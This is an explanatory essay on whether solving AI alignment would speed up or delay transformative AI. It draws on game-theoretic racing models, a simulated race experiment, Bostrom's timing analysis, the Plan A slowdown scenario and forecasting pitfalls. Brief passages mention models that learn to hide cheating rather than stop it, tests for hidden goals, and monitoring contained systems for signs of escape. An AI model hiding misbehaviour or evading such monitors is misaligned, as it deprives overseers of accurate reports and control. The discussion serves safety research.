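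Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because each contains 1 − g, the speed that firms give up when they pace. If safety advances at nearly full speed, they give up very little by staying safe. But when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps racing firms closer to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for the kinds of hazard they consider, this effect never outweighs the reduction in lost speed. However, if risk builds up gradually from zero instead of jumping at the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is almost 1.

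### An example with dates

Let λ = 0.6, α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, and treat one unit of time as ten years. The hazard above the threshold is then 6% a year, and firms discount profits at 30% a year. Suppose both firms start at the threshold and TAI requires one more unit of capability, which takes ten years at full speed.

| Safety speed g | Lower and upper cutoffs for λ | What is an equilibrium | Speed of capabilities | Years to TAI without a disaster |
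|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 and 1.6 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | 1 if they race | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Both racing and pacing | 1 or 0.5 | 10 or 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing, but not racing | 0.8 | 12.5 |

Increasing g from 0.2 to 0.5 can double the time to TAI, because firms can then sustain a slowdown. A further increase to 0.8 brings TAI forward by seven and a half years if the firms were already pacing, but delays it by two and a half years if they were racing. Racing leads to TAI sooner, but with a 45% chance of disaster within the ten years it takes.

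Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with these values of α and β, racing is the only possible outcome when r + λ is greater than 5. Here r + λ is 3.6, so their result doesn't rule out other outcomes at g = 0.2.

A full solution to alignment would undo the delay caused by pacing. If a breakthrough puts the safety threshold far ahead of capability, even firms that follow the pacing strategy return to speed 1, because they no longer need to wait. With g = 0.8, a breakthrough that adds two years' worth of full-speed progress to the threshold is enough for firms to race all the way to TAI without crossing it, arriving in 10 years instead of 12.5. If it adds one year's worth, they race for 5 years, pace for 6.25, and arrive in 11.25. Better safety can therefore lengthen the timeline while it makes pacing worthwhile, and shorten it again once pacing is unnecessary.

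Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. If they begin slightly above the threshold, the pacing strategy requires them to stop completely until safety catches up. In this example with g = 0.8, two equally capable firms would stop only if they were no more than about 13 months of full-speed progress past the threshold, and the pause would last at most 17 months. If they are further past it, the lost growth and continued risk during a pause outweigh the benefits, so they race. With g = 0.5, the limit is only about two months of progress. A moderate improvement in safety research may therefore do nothing to slow firms whose systems are already well beyond what they can make safe.

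### Secrecy and trust

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide each new model for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm can then secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

In the example, when g = 0.5, pacing remains an equilibrium only if the hidden period is no longer than about ten and a half months. When g = 0.8, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the hidden period is, because the risk is high enough relative to the sacrifice that a firm would pace even if its rival raced. When g = 0.2, openness makes no difference because pacing is never sustainable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the hidden period by working inside companies.

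This conclusion seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information made the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in that model choose their safety level once, so they can use information about how close a rival is to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but they can't reward a rival for being careful.

Even when firms can respond, more openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop developing but cannot restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a similar position in January 2026. He answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too.

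Whether such firms stop depends on trust, which in this model means each firm's confidence that its rival is rational rather than one that will never stop. Both firms race until disaster happens if trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can initially make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

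A safety breakthrough could raise or lower trust between competing developers. If one company shares a method that all its rivals can check, they may become more confident that they can slow down together. If it keeps the method secret, they may assume it is about to move faster.

### What people did in a simulated race

In the models, firms calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do in a simple race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a comprehension test.

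Each participant played a technology company competing with one other participant:

1. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps.
2. Each player also earned a small payment. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, 2 units each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
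3. The game lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending.
4. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2. If they were level, they split the prize.
5. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

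Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Safe more often than those who faced 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data. The 90% group chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time, and the 60% group 55.8%. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

In the 10% group, the figure was 64.0%. That fits risk compensation, since people with better protection took more chances, but the evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how people behaved in the others, and recruited it at different times. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in risk-taking was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in a regression that accounted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble.

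Even if the difference is real, people compensated only slightly. Someone who chose Unsafe at their group's average rate would face a setback risk of about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. Without any change in behaviour, the risk would have fallen to 5.6%, so riskier choices offset less than one percentage point of a reduction of nearly 28.

The opponent's last choice seemed to matter more. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. However, in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

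The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their opponent Safe, being behind was instead estimated to make that player less likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against treating either as causal.

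The experiment also differs from an AI race because a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster caused by AI could hurt everyone. Online participants playing for a few pounds may behave differently from executives with boards, investors and months to decide. The results offer some support for the idea that competitors copy each other, which makes both racing and pacing self-reinforcing. They provide little evidence about how large risk compensation would be at an AI company.

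### How racing affects safety research

In the model from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. This is probably its least realistic assumption, because the companies that are racing also do much of the safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they will have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Competition also encourages companies to move people and AI systems from safety to capabilities.

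Racing also makes some safety research less useful. Much of the field measures risk, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. These tests can prevent a disaster only if someone is willing to stop when the results are bad. Methods for containing or supervising models work only up to a certain level of capability, so they also depend on developers being able to stop there.

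If this is right, firms may underestimate how well pacing would work. During a race they might see safety advancing at 0.5, when it would advance at 0.8 if they slowed down and reassigned their staff. In the example above, pacing would be stable at 0.8, but firms that expected 0.5 would think a race was equally likely. Anthropic moved staff to safety projects during its latest delay, which suggests that slowing down can free people for this work.

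Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the main argument on the other side. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and they increasingly use such models to do the research. Slowing capabilities would then slow safety as well. Suppose safety advances at 0.8 while firms race, but half of that progress depends on new frontier models. The firms could then stay on the threshold only by slowing to about 0.67, and TAI would take 15 years instead of 12.5. If all safety progress depended on new models, safety would slow in proportion to capabilities, and the firms could not stay on the threshold at any speed.

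The truth is probably in between, because better models speed up repairs to known faults more than they speed up overall safety assessments. Researchers can also keep learning from a powerful model after its developer stops building a stronger one.

The number of firms is another limitation. Risk in the model depends on the most capable system, so a company that slows down while a rival is ahead and still racing does not reduce the danger. With several companies in different countries, one that ignores the risk could keep advancing the frontier even if all the others slowed down. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Companies that also care about harm to others would find it easier to slow down.

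Finally, the model fixes the top speed at 1, although AI is already speeding up AI research. If the top speed is v, the cutoffs become (v − g)(α − β) and (v − g)α. With safety advancing at 0.8 and a top speed of 1, the firms in the example had good reason to pace. If automation raises the top speed to 1.5 but safety still advances at 0.8, the cutoffs rise to 0.7 and 1.4. The hazard of 0.6 is then too low to sustain pacing, and firms that race would reach TAI in under seven years if no disaster came first. Safety would have to advance at 0.9 or more to keep pacing stable at that top speed.

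## What changes if developers or governments agree to slow down

If developers have agreed to hold back until AI is safer, solving alignment could bring powerful AI forward by several years, because they would be waiting for a solution. It could save only a few months in a race, where developers do not wait for alignment to be solved.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares the two cases. His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI lab divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

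The chance of a catastrophe depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving and how much the labs have learned about safety:

hazard rate = (danger of the current system + danger of new advances × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, and so cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives this knowledge time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous system.

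In a model with three racing labs, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab counts only its own third of the danger. Arriving earlier also improves a lab's chance of becoming the market leader. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083. If a common rule sets one pace for all three labs to maximise their joint profits, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify the extra month. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

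These inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and he set the strength of competition to produce that share. The model is therefore not evidence that a real race would take 18 months, but it is useful for comparing a race with a slowdown under the same assumptions.

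### How much time a solution could save

With Gan's values, the length of the takeoff period in months, T, depends on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, x:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Suppose a solution at the start of the period removed all the danger, and the labs put everything except the 5% for safety into capability research. Then x is 0.95, the right-hand side is about 2.33, and T is 14.6 months. Gan does not calculate what a solution would save, but subtracting 14.6 months from his results gives an upper limit:

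| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Most a solution could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% | Nothing |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% | 3 months |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% | 13 months |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% | 15 months |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% | 54 months |

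The actual time saved would be smaller because a lab that stopped serving customers would have no income. With four or five labs, solving alignment would save no time, since competition has already pushed them to maximum speed.

The 54 months depend on an extreme slowdown in which capability research gets only 0.06% of computing power. Governments and companies might never agree to that, and they would probably accept something closer to the fourth row. The result would also change if a full-speed race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, because Gan's common rule would then allow more research. The takeoff period under the formula would be about 48 months, and a solution would save at most 34 months.

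If alignment is solved well into a long slowdown, the labs can reach the milestone soon afterward by switching to full speed. If the solution arrives two years into the 69-month period, they have 16 times as much computing power as they started with and finish less than five months later. If it arrives after four years, they finish about a month later.

Partial progress matters too. Gan varies how much the labs learn from each month of safety research and reports the share of computing power they would then choose for capability research. Putting those shares into the formula gives:

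| Speed of safety learning | Three racing labs | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the baseline | 14.6 months | About 84 months |
| Baseline | 18 months | 69 months |
| 1.25 times the baseline | 16.9 months | 58 months |
| Twice the baseline | 14.6 months | 40 months |

A 25% improvement saves about one month when labs race and 11 months when they follow a common rule. Bad news about alignment makes labs wait longer under the common rule but less in a race, because racing labs then learn too little from each month of waiting to justify falling behind.

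Suppose labs under the common rule wrongly believed the danger was gone and worked at full speed from the start. They would finish in 14.6 months, the same as after a true solution, but with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Gan's common rule serves the labs' own profits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks what timing would be best for everyone now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient can die in the meantime.

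In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it cures ageing. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, but waiting may be better if safety research lowers that chance over time. Suppose the risk is 20% and halves every year. Waiting a year lowers it by 10 percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, which barely makes up for the deaths.

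More exactly, his assumptions imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

34 ÷ (35 + 1,400c)

where c is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, c is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, c is 0.693 and the threshold is 3.4%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
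|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if safety progresses at 1% a year, more than nine years at 10%, and less than two years at 90%. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern among competing firms, where better safety research can first make a slowdown possible and later make it unnecessary.

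The long delays depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the centuries that superintelligence might add count for much less. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, this discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

Bostrom also considers a pause after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system. In one version, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% after that. If AGI is available immediately and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause is about 1.3 years. If AGI would otherwise be ten years away, he finds it better to develop it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. On this view, the readiness date should come earlier, even though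 the developer then waits to release the system.

These results are advice for a single decision-maker who counts only existing people. They do not predict what companies will do, and Bostrom leaves future generations for another paper. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be justified for their sake if waiting reduced extinction risk. A cure for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would also change the best length of pause. If deaths from other causes fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

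### A plan to wait until 2040

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the US and Chinese governments take control of the pace of AI development.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, explains how it would work. The two governments would first locate the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They would then set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use millions or billions of copies of it to work on alignment and other problems.

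These systems might be misaligned, so safety at this stage depends mainly on keeping them inside guarded data centres while other AI systems and people monitor them. People give the systems authority over matters such as nuclear weapons only once they are very certain the systems are aligned, around 2040 in the scenario. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is partly for the sake of the story. Superintelligence requires a higher standard of alignment, and if the trusted systems said they needed until 2100 to reach it, he would give them that time.

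In this scenario, an alignment solution in 2035 could bring superintelligence forward by up to five years. Without the agreement, the solution would come too late to affect the arrival date, because the race would have produced superintelligence in 2030. But a solution might not end the slowdown immediately, because the plan is also meant to spread the benefits of AI, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their write-up of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

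The date of TAI would change much less than the date of superintelligence. In the scenario, human-level systems take over most white-collar work and produce double-digit or even triple-digit yearly economic growth well before 2040. That would meet most definitions of TAI. An alignment solution in 2037 would bring superintelligence forward, but TAI would already have arrived during the slowdown.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than the plan does. Agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Either side might also hide some chips. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would take more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms will also improve until much smaller computers can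 train dangerous systems. A slowdown can therefore end before alignment is solved, so forecasters should not assume that AI development will pause for as long as alignment takes.

### Should the slowdown be longer, or not happen at all?

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan would not slow AI enough. One argued that restricting large data centres is not enough if researchers can still publish better algorithms, because someone may find a way to run superintelligence on modest hardware. He preferred a ban on new models, with penalties for spreading the relevant research. He put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control at 98% if the leading labs continued much as they have.

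This conflicts directly with the plan's preference for openness. In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately slows the labs to the pace set by the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. But his model leaves out foreign rivals, who could use what the labs publish. The project replied to the commenter that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter limits if governments would support them.

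Another commenter favoured a delay of more than 25 years, and one suggested using the time to raise human intelligence. He thought people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The project includes a longer halt, called Plan S, as a serious alternative that might be better than Plan A. The choice partly depends on whether solving alignment requires more capable AI. If it does, a complete halt delays the solution as well as the danger. Stopping at human-level AI has less benefit if alignment mainly needs slow human thought.

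People who oppose slowing down also give different reasons. Bostrom points to the 170,000 people who die every day, many from conditions that superintelligence might cure. He accepts short pauses but warns that badly implemented ones could do more harm than good. Others fear that a rival country would get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for policies that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

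Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could leave the United States behind, start a war or produce AI that nobody controls. They also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would lose less by slowing down than opponents of a slowdown fear.

Solving alignment would answer only some of these objections. It would remove the main reason for a slowdown, as Bostrom's patient is waiting for it to do. But politicians who want to beat China have a reason to hurry whether or not AI is aligned. Where they already set the pace, a solution wouldn't speed up development much.

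### What developers agreed to in 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* brought the idea of an agreed slowdown into mainstream politics in September. ANI reported that he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Neither promise limits how fast a company can develop AI, although outside evaluators could make a later limit easier to check.

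On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention the speed of development.

In Gan's model, such an agreement makes AI safer but does not slow the race. If it led every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would take the extra computing power from customers, put 75% into capability research and finish in about 16 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. This assumes that labs ignore the income they lose by serving fewer customers, so real companies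 would probably speed up less.

One lab cannot delay transformative AI much by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power and finish after about 20 months. Solving alignment would then make transformative AI arrive at most five or six months sooner.

Anthropic's delay in starting its next model is this kind of restraint, and Amodei can end it without anyone else's consent. An agreement would have to limit several competitors before solving alignment could bring transformative AI forward by close to as many years as in Gan's common-rule case.

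Any estimate of a solution's effect therefore depends on the chance of such an agreement. The people who wrote Plan A put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%. Weaker agreements are more likely, but they would cause less delay for a solution to remove.

### How alignment news affects support for a slowdown

Solving alignment would rightly weaken the case for slowing down. Partial progress is harder to judge because it can remove the failures people notice while leaving more dangerous ones. If a company trains its models to stop cheating in obvious ways, it will have fewer embarrassing incidents, and politicians may lose interest in slowing down even if the models have only learned to hide the cheating.

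Tests that reveal failures can have the opposite effect. In the Plan A scenario, several alarming incidents convince the US government that the situation is getting out of control. The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern, since Amodei's essay and the accord followed the break-in at Hugging Face within three months. But the timing doesn't prove that the break-in caused them, and concern about Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year focused mainly on its hacking ability. Moreover, the accord promised more oversight, not slower development.

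Bostrom models how safety tests affect someone who can choose when to launch. The decision-maker does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another 20%, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 30% risk, for example, has a 70% chance of passing. The decision-maker launches earlier if the system passes and later if it fails.

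In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the tests lengthened the average wait before launch in four of the eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four. In one scenario, the average wait rose from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the average risk at launch fell from 23% to 21%. In another, the wait fell from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rose slightly, from 15% to 17%, because good results made an earlier launch worthwhile. More evidence about alignment can therefore lead people to launch sooner and accept more risk, even when they use it well.

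Real governments may respond more strongly to a failed test than to a long series of passes, because a failure can attract attention that passes do not. But companies often control which results the public sees, so restraint is more likely if outsiders can run the tests and publish the failures.

Better alignment could also make a slowdown easier to maintain. *Introducing Plan A* relies on AI advisers that voters and politicians can trust, and on AI systems that monitor other systems for signs of escape. An AI that reports honestly to both the US and China might help them maintain an agreement. If alignment research produced trustworthy monitors before it made superintelligence safe, it could at first delay transformative AI.

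## Why a conditional forecast can mislead about cause

A forecaster who wants to know how solving alignment would change the date of AGI could estimate the chance of AGI by 2032 if researchers solve alignment by 2030, and the chance if they don't. If the estimates are 66% and 36%, a solution could be raising the chance by 30 percentage points, but the estimates could also be the same if a solution had no effect.

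Both answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event among the possible futures in which another event happens. An interventional forecast gives the probability of the one event if someone brought about the other from outside, leaving its usual causes unchanged. Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(AGI | solution) and the interventional forecast as P(AGI | do(solution)).

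The blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who takes the vitamin, suggest that taking it may reduce the risk of death a little.

### A 30-point gap with no effect

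Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI automates much of AI research within the next few years. Early automation would help alignment research and capabilities research alike, so it raises the chance of a solution by 2030 from 10% to 50% and the chance of AGI by 2032 from 20% to 80%. The solution itself does nothing to the date of AGI. In 1,000 possible futures, the numbers would be:

| | Solution by 2030 | AGI by 2032 among these | No solution by 2030 | AGI by 2032 among these |
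|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early automation (400 futures) | 200 | 160 | 200 | 160 |
| No early automation (600 futures) | 60 | 12 | 540 | 108 |
| All 1,000 futures | 260 | 172 (66%) | 740 | 268 (36%) |

In each of the first two rows, AGI is equally common with and without a solution. The gap appears only in the totals, because 77% of futures with a solution had early automation, compared with 27% of futures without one. News of a solution would be good evidence that automation had happened, and automation makes AGI likely.

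Suppose someone gives researchers a solution in every future, including those where they would not have found one. Automation still happens in 400 futures and AGI still arrives in 440. AGI would also arrive in 440 if someone instead prevented every solution, so the interventional forecast is 44% either way.

A forecaster who knows the common cause can calculate this directly:

P(AGI | do(solution)) = sum over c of P(AGI | solution, c) × P(c)

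Here c is the state of automation, and the result is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The conditional forecast uses the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, but weights them by how common automation is among futures where alignment is solved.

This correction works only if the forecaster has thought of every important common cause. The forecaster must also measure how automated research was before alignment was solved. A solution might let companies hand more research over to AI, and holding that later automation fixed would remove part of the effect the forecaster wants to measure.

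A common cause can even make an effect appear to have the opposite sign. Suppose a solution made AGI by 2032 less likely by 10 points in every future, perhaps because it helped developers keep to a slower pace. AGI would then arrive by 2032 in 146 of the 260 futures with a solution, or 56%. This is still 20 points higher than the 36% without one, so a solution that delayed AGI would appear to have sped it up.

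Other common causes have the opposite effect. A long international slowdown would give alignment researchers more time and make AGI by 2032 less likely, so solving alignment would be evidence that AGI will arrive later. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the conditional gap is always too high or always too low.

### When AGI finds the solution

Causation can also run the other way, because AGI could solve alignment. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 20% chance of arriving in 2030–32 and a 60% chance of arriving later. Whenever AGI arrives, people have a 10% chance of solving alignment by the end of 2030. If AGI arrives by the end of 2029 and people haven't solved alignment, AGI has a 50% chance of doing so by the end of 2030.

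In 1,000 futures, 190 have an alignment solution by 2030, and AGI arrives by 2032 in 130 of those (68%). Of the 810 futures without a solution by 2030, 270 have AGI by 2032 (33%). The solution again has no effect on when AGI arrives, yet the two rates differ by 35 percentage points.

Forecasting platforms publish questions with this problem. Metaculus' *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027* (2023) is a pair of conditional questions about whether Sam Altman would be OpenAI's next permanent chief executive. One applied if OpenAI announced a solution by the deadline, and the other if it didn't. The pair opened on 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within the week. A solution announced in 2027 could not have caused his return, so any gap between the two forecasts had to come from something else, such as a belief that the choice of chief executive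 would affect OpenAI's chances of solving alignment or claiming that it had.

### Why solutions seem to come with late AGI

Counting only solutions found before AGI rules out reverse causation. But it creates a different bias, because researchers have more time to find a solution if AGI comes late.

Suppose AGI will arrive at the start of either 2031 or 2041, with equal probability. From the start of 2027, researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving alignment if they haven't already, and solving it doesn't change when AGI arrives. They have a 19% chance of solving it before the early date and a 51% chance before the late one. AGI therefore has a 27% chance of arriving in 2031 if they solve alignment first, and a 63% chance if they don't. On average, AGI arrives 3.6 years later in futures where they solve alignment first, even though solving it doesn't delay AGI.

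Medical researchers call this immortal time bias. Patients who receive a heart transplant must have survived the wait for one, so a simple comparison with patients who never received one makes transplants look better than they are.

The usual remedy is to fix a date in advance. A forecaster can pick the end of 2030, drop the futures in which AGI has already arrived, and compare those with an alignment solution by then to those without one. In the example, AGI by 2032 has a 50% chance in both groups, which is the right answer. This also rules out reverse causation, since an AGI that doesn't yet exist can't have found the solution. A commenter on *AI risk microdynamics survey* wanted a question about a test for misalignment to apply only if nobody had built AGI, because the commenter expected an aligned superintelligence to develop the test within days.

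Fixing a date does not remove a common cause, because AI that falls short of AGI can still speed up both alignment and capabilities research before the end of 2030.

### How existing forecasts handle the two dates

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard. They then tried to draw timelines for when alignment would be solved, which very few of them had considered before. The few who gave a date settled on about 2037. Some of the group later turned this into a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. They randomly sampled dates from it, separately sampled AGI dates from Metaculus' forecast for a weak form of AGI, and found that the solution came first 58.73% of the time.

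Readers objected that the two dates are unlikely to be independent. The group agreed and said it had done the calculation only to show that such a probability could be worked out. The bell curve also implies a 7% chance that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting.

A positive correlation between the two dates makes the event that the forecaster already expects first more likely to come first. Suppose the AGI date also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. If the dates are independent, an average AGI date about three years after the average solution date reproduces the 58.73% chance that the solution comes first. That chance rises to 62% at a correlation of 0.5 and 76% at 0.9. If AGI's average date is three years earlier than the solution's, the chance falls from 41% with independent dates to 38% and 24% at the same correlations.

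Reverse causation can mislead more. A forecaster might be certain that AGI will solve alignment exactly one year after it arrives, but unsure when it will arrive. In this forecast, the solution never comes before AGI. But if someone draws the two dates independently from the forecaster's timelines, each with a ten-year standard deviation, the solution comes first 47% of the time. Anyone who asks for a solution date should therefore say whether solutions found by AGI count.

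In April 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that people would solve the control problem before AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other methods, such as restricting what an AI can do. The question resolves negatively if the solution comes after AGI but before superintelligence. By October 2024 the forecast had fallen to 1%. In November 2025 the median was still 1%, with a mean of 4.5% among 212 forecasters, on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, which specifies "weak" AGI.

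Shorter AGI timelines, rather than growing pessimism about alignment, might explain much of the fall from 10% to 1%. In April 2022, Metaculus' median AGI date was 2037, and a 10% chance spread over those 15 years is about 0.7% a year. In October 2024, the median date for weak AGI was April 2028, and the same yearly chance over three and a half years comes to about 2.4%. The comparison is rough because the 2037 date was for a more demanding kind of AGI, so the forecasters probably had fewer than 15 years in mind, which would mean a higher yearly chance.

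In mid-2026 the Metaculus medians were 3 September 2027 for the first weakly general AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. The first date was little more than a year away, so a low chance of solving the control problem in time is little evidence of whether people will solve it later.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* has a fixed deadline of 30 June 2027, so a later arrival of AGI wouldn't give researchers more time to meet it. The user NMorrison (2023) opened the question on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI's goal was to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. On 6 June 2026, the forecast from 218 forecasters was 1%, the same as in September 2025. This is the chance of an announcement, which isn't quite the chance of a solution, because OpenAI could make a false announcement or solve the problem without announcing it.

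Manifold, where people bet with play money, had a similar question with a later deadline. In September 2025, traders on *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* put the chance of such a statement before 2030 at 21%. There were only about a dozen traders, so the figure is weak evidence.

Another small Manifold market, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, covers the reverse direction. In October 2025 it gave a 35% chance that, a year after AGI, leading AI researchers and leading AI systems will say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. The 35% and Metaculus' 1% come from different questions and very different numbers of people, but together they suggest that some forecasters expect agreement on safety to come after AGI. If so, a question that counts any solution by a certain date will include many solutions that AGI made possible.

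Some forecasts condition in the opposite direction, giving the chance of catastrophe for each AGI date. One forecaster put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 65% if AGI came before 2025, 60% if it came in 2025–30, and progressively less for later dates, down to 45% after 2060. One reason for the decline was that longer timelines leave more time for technical work and for building up the field.

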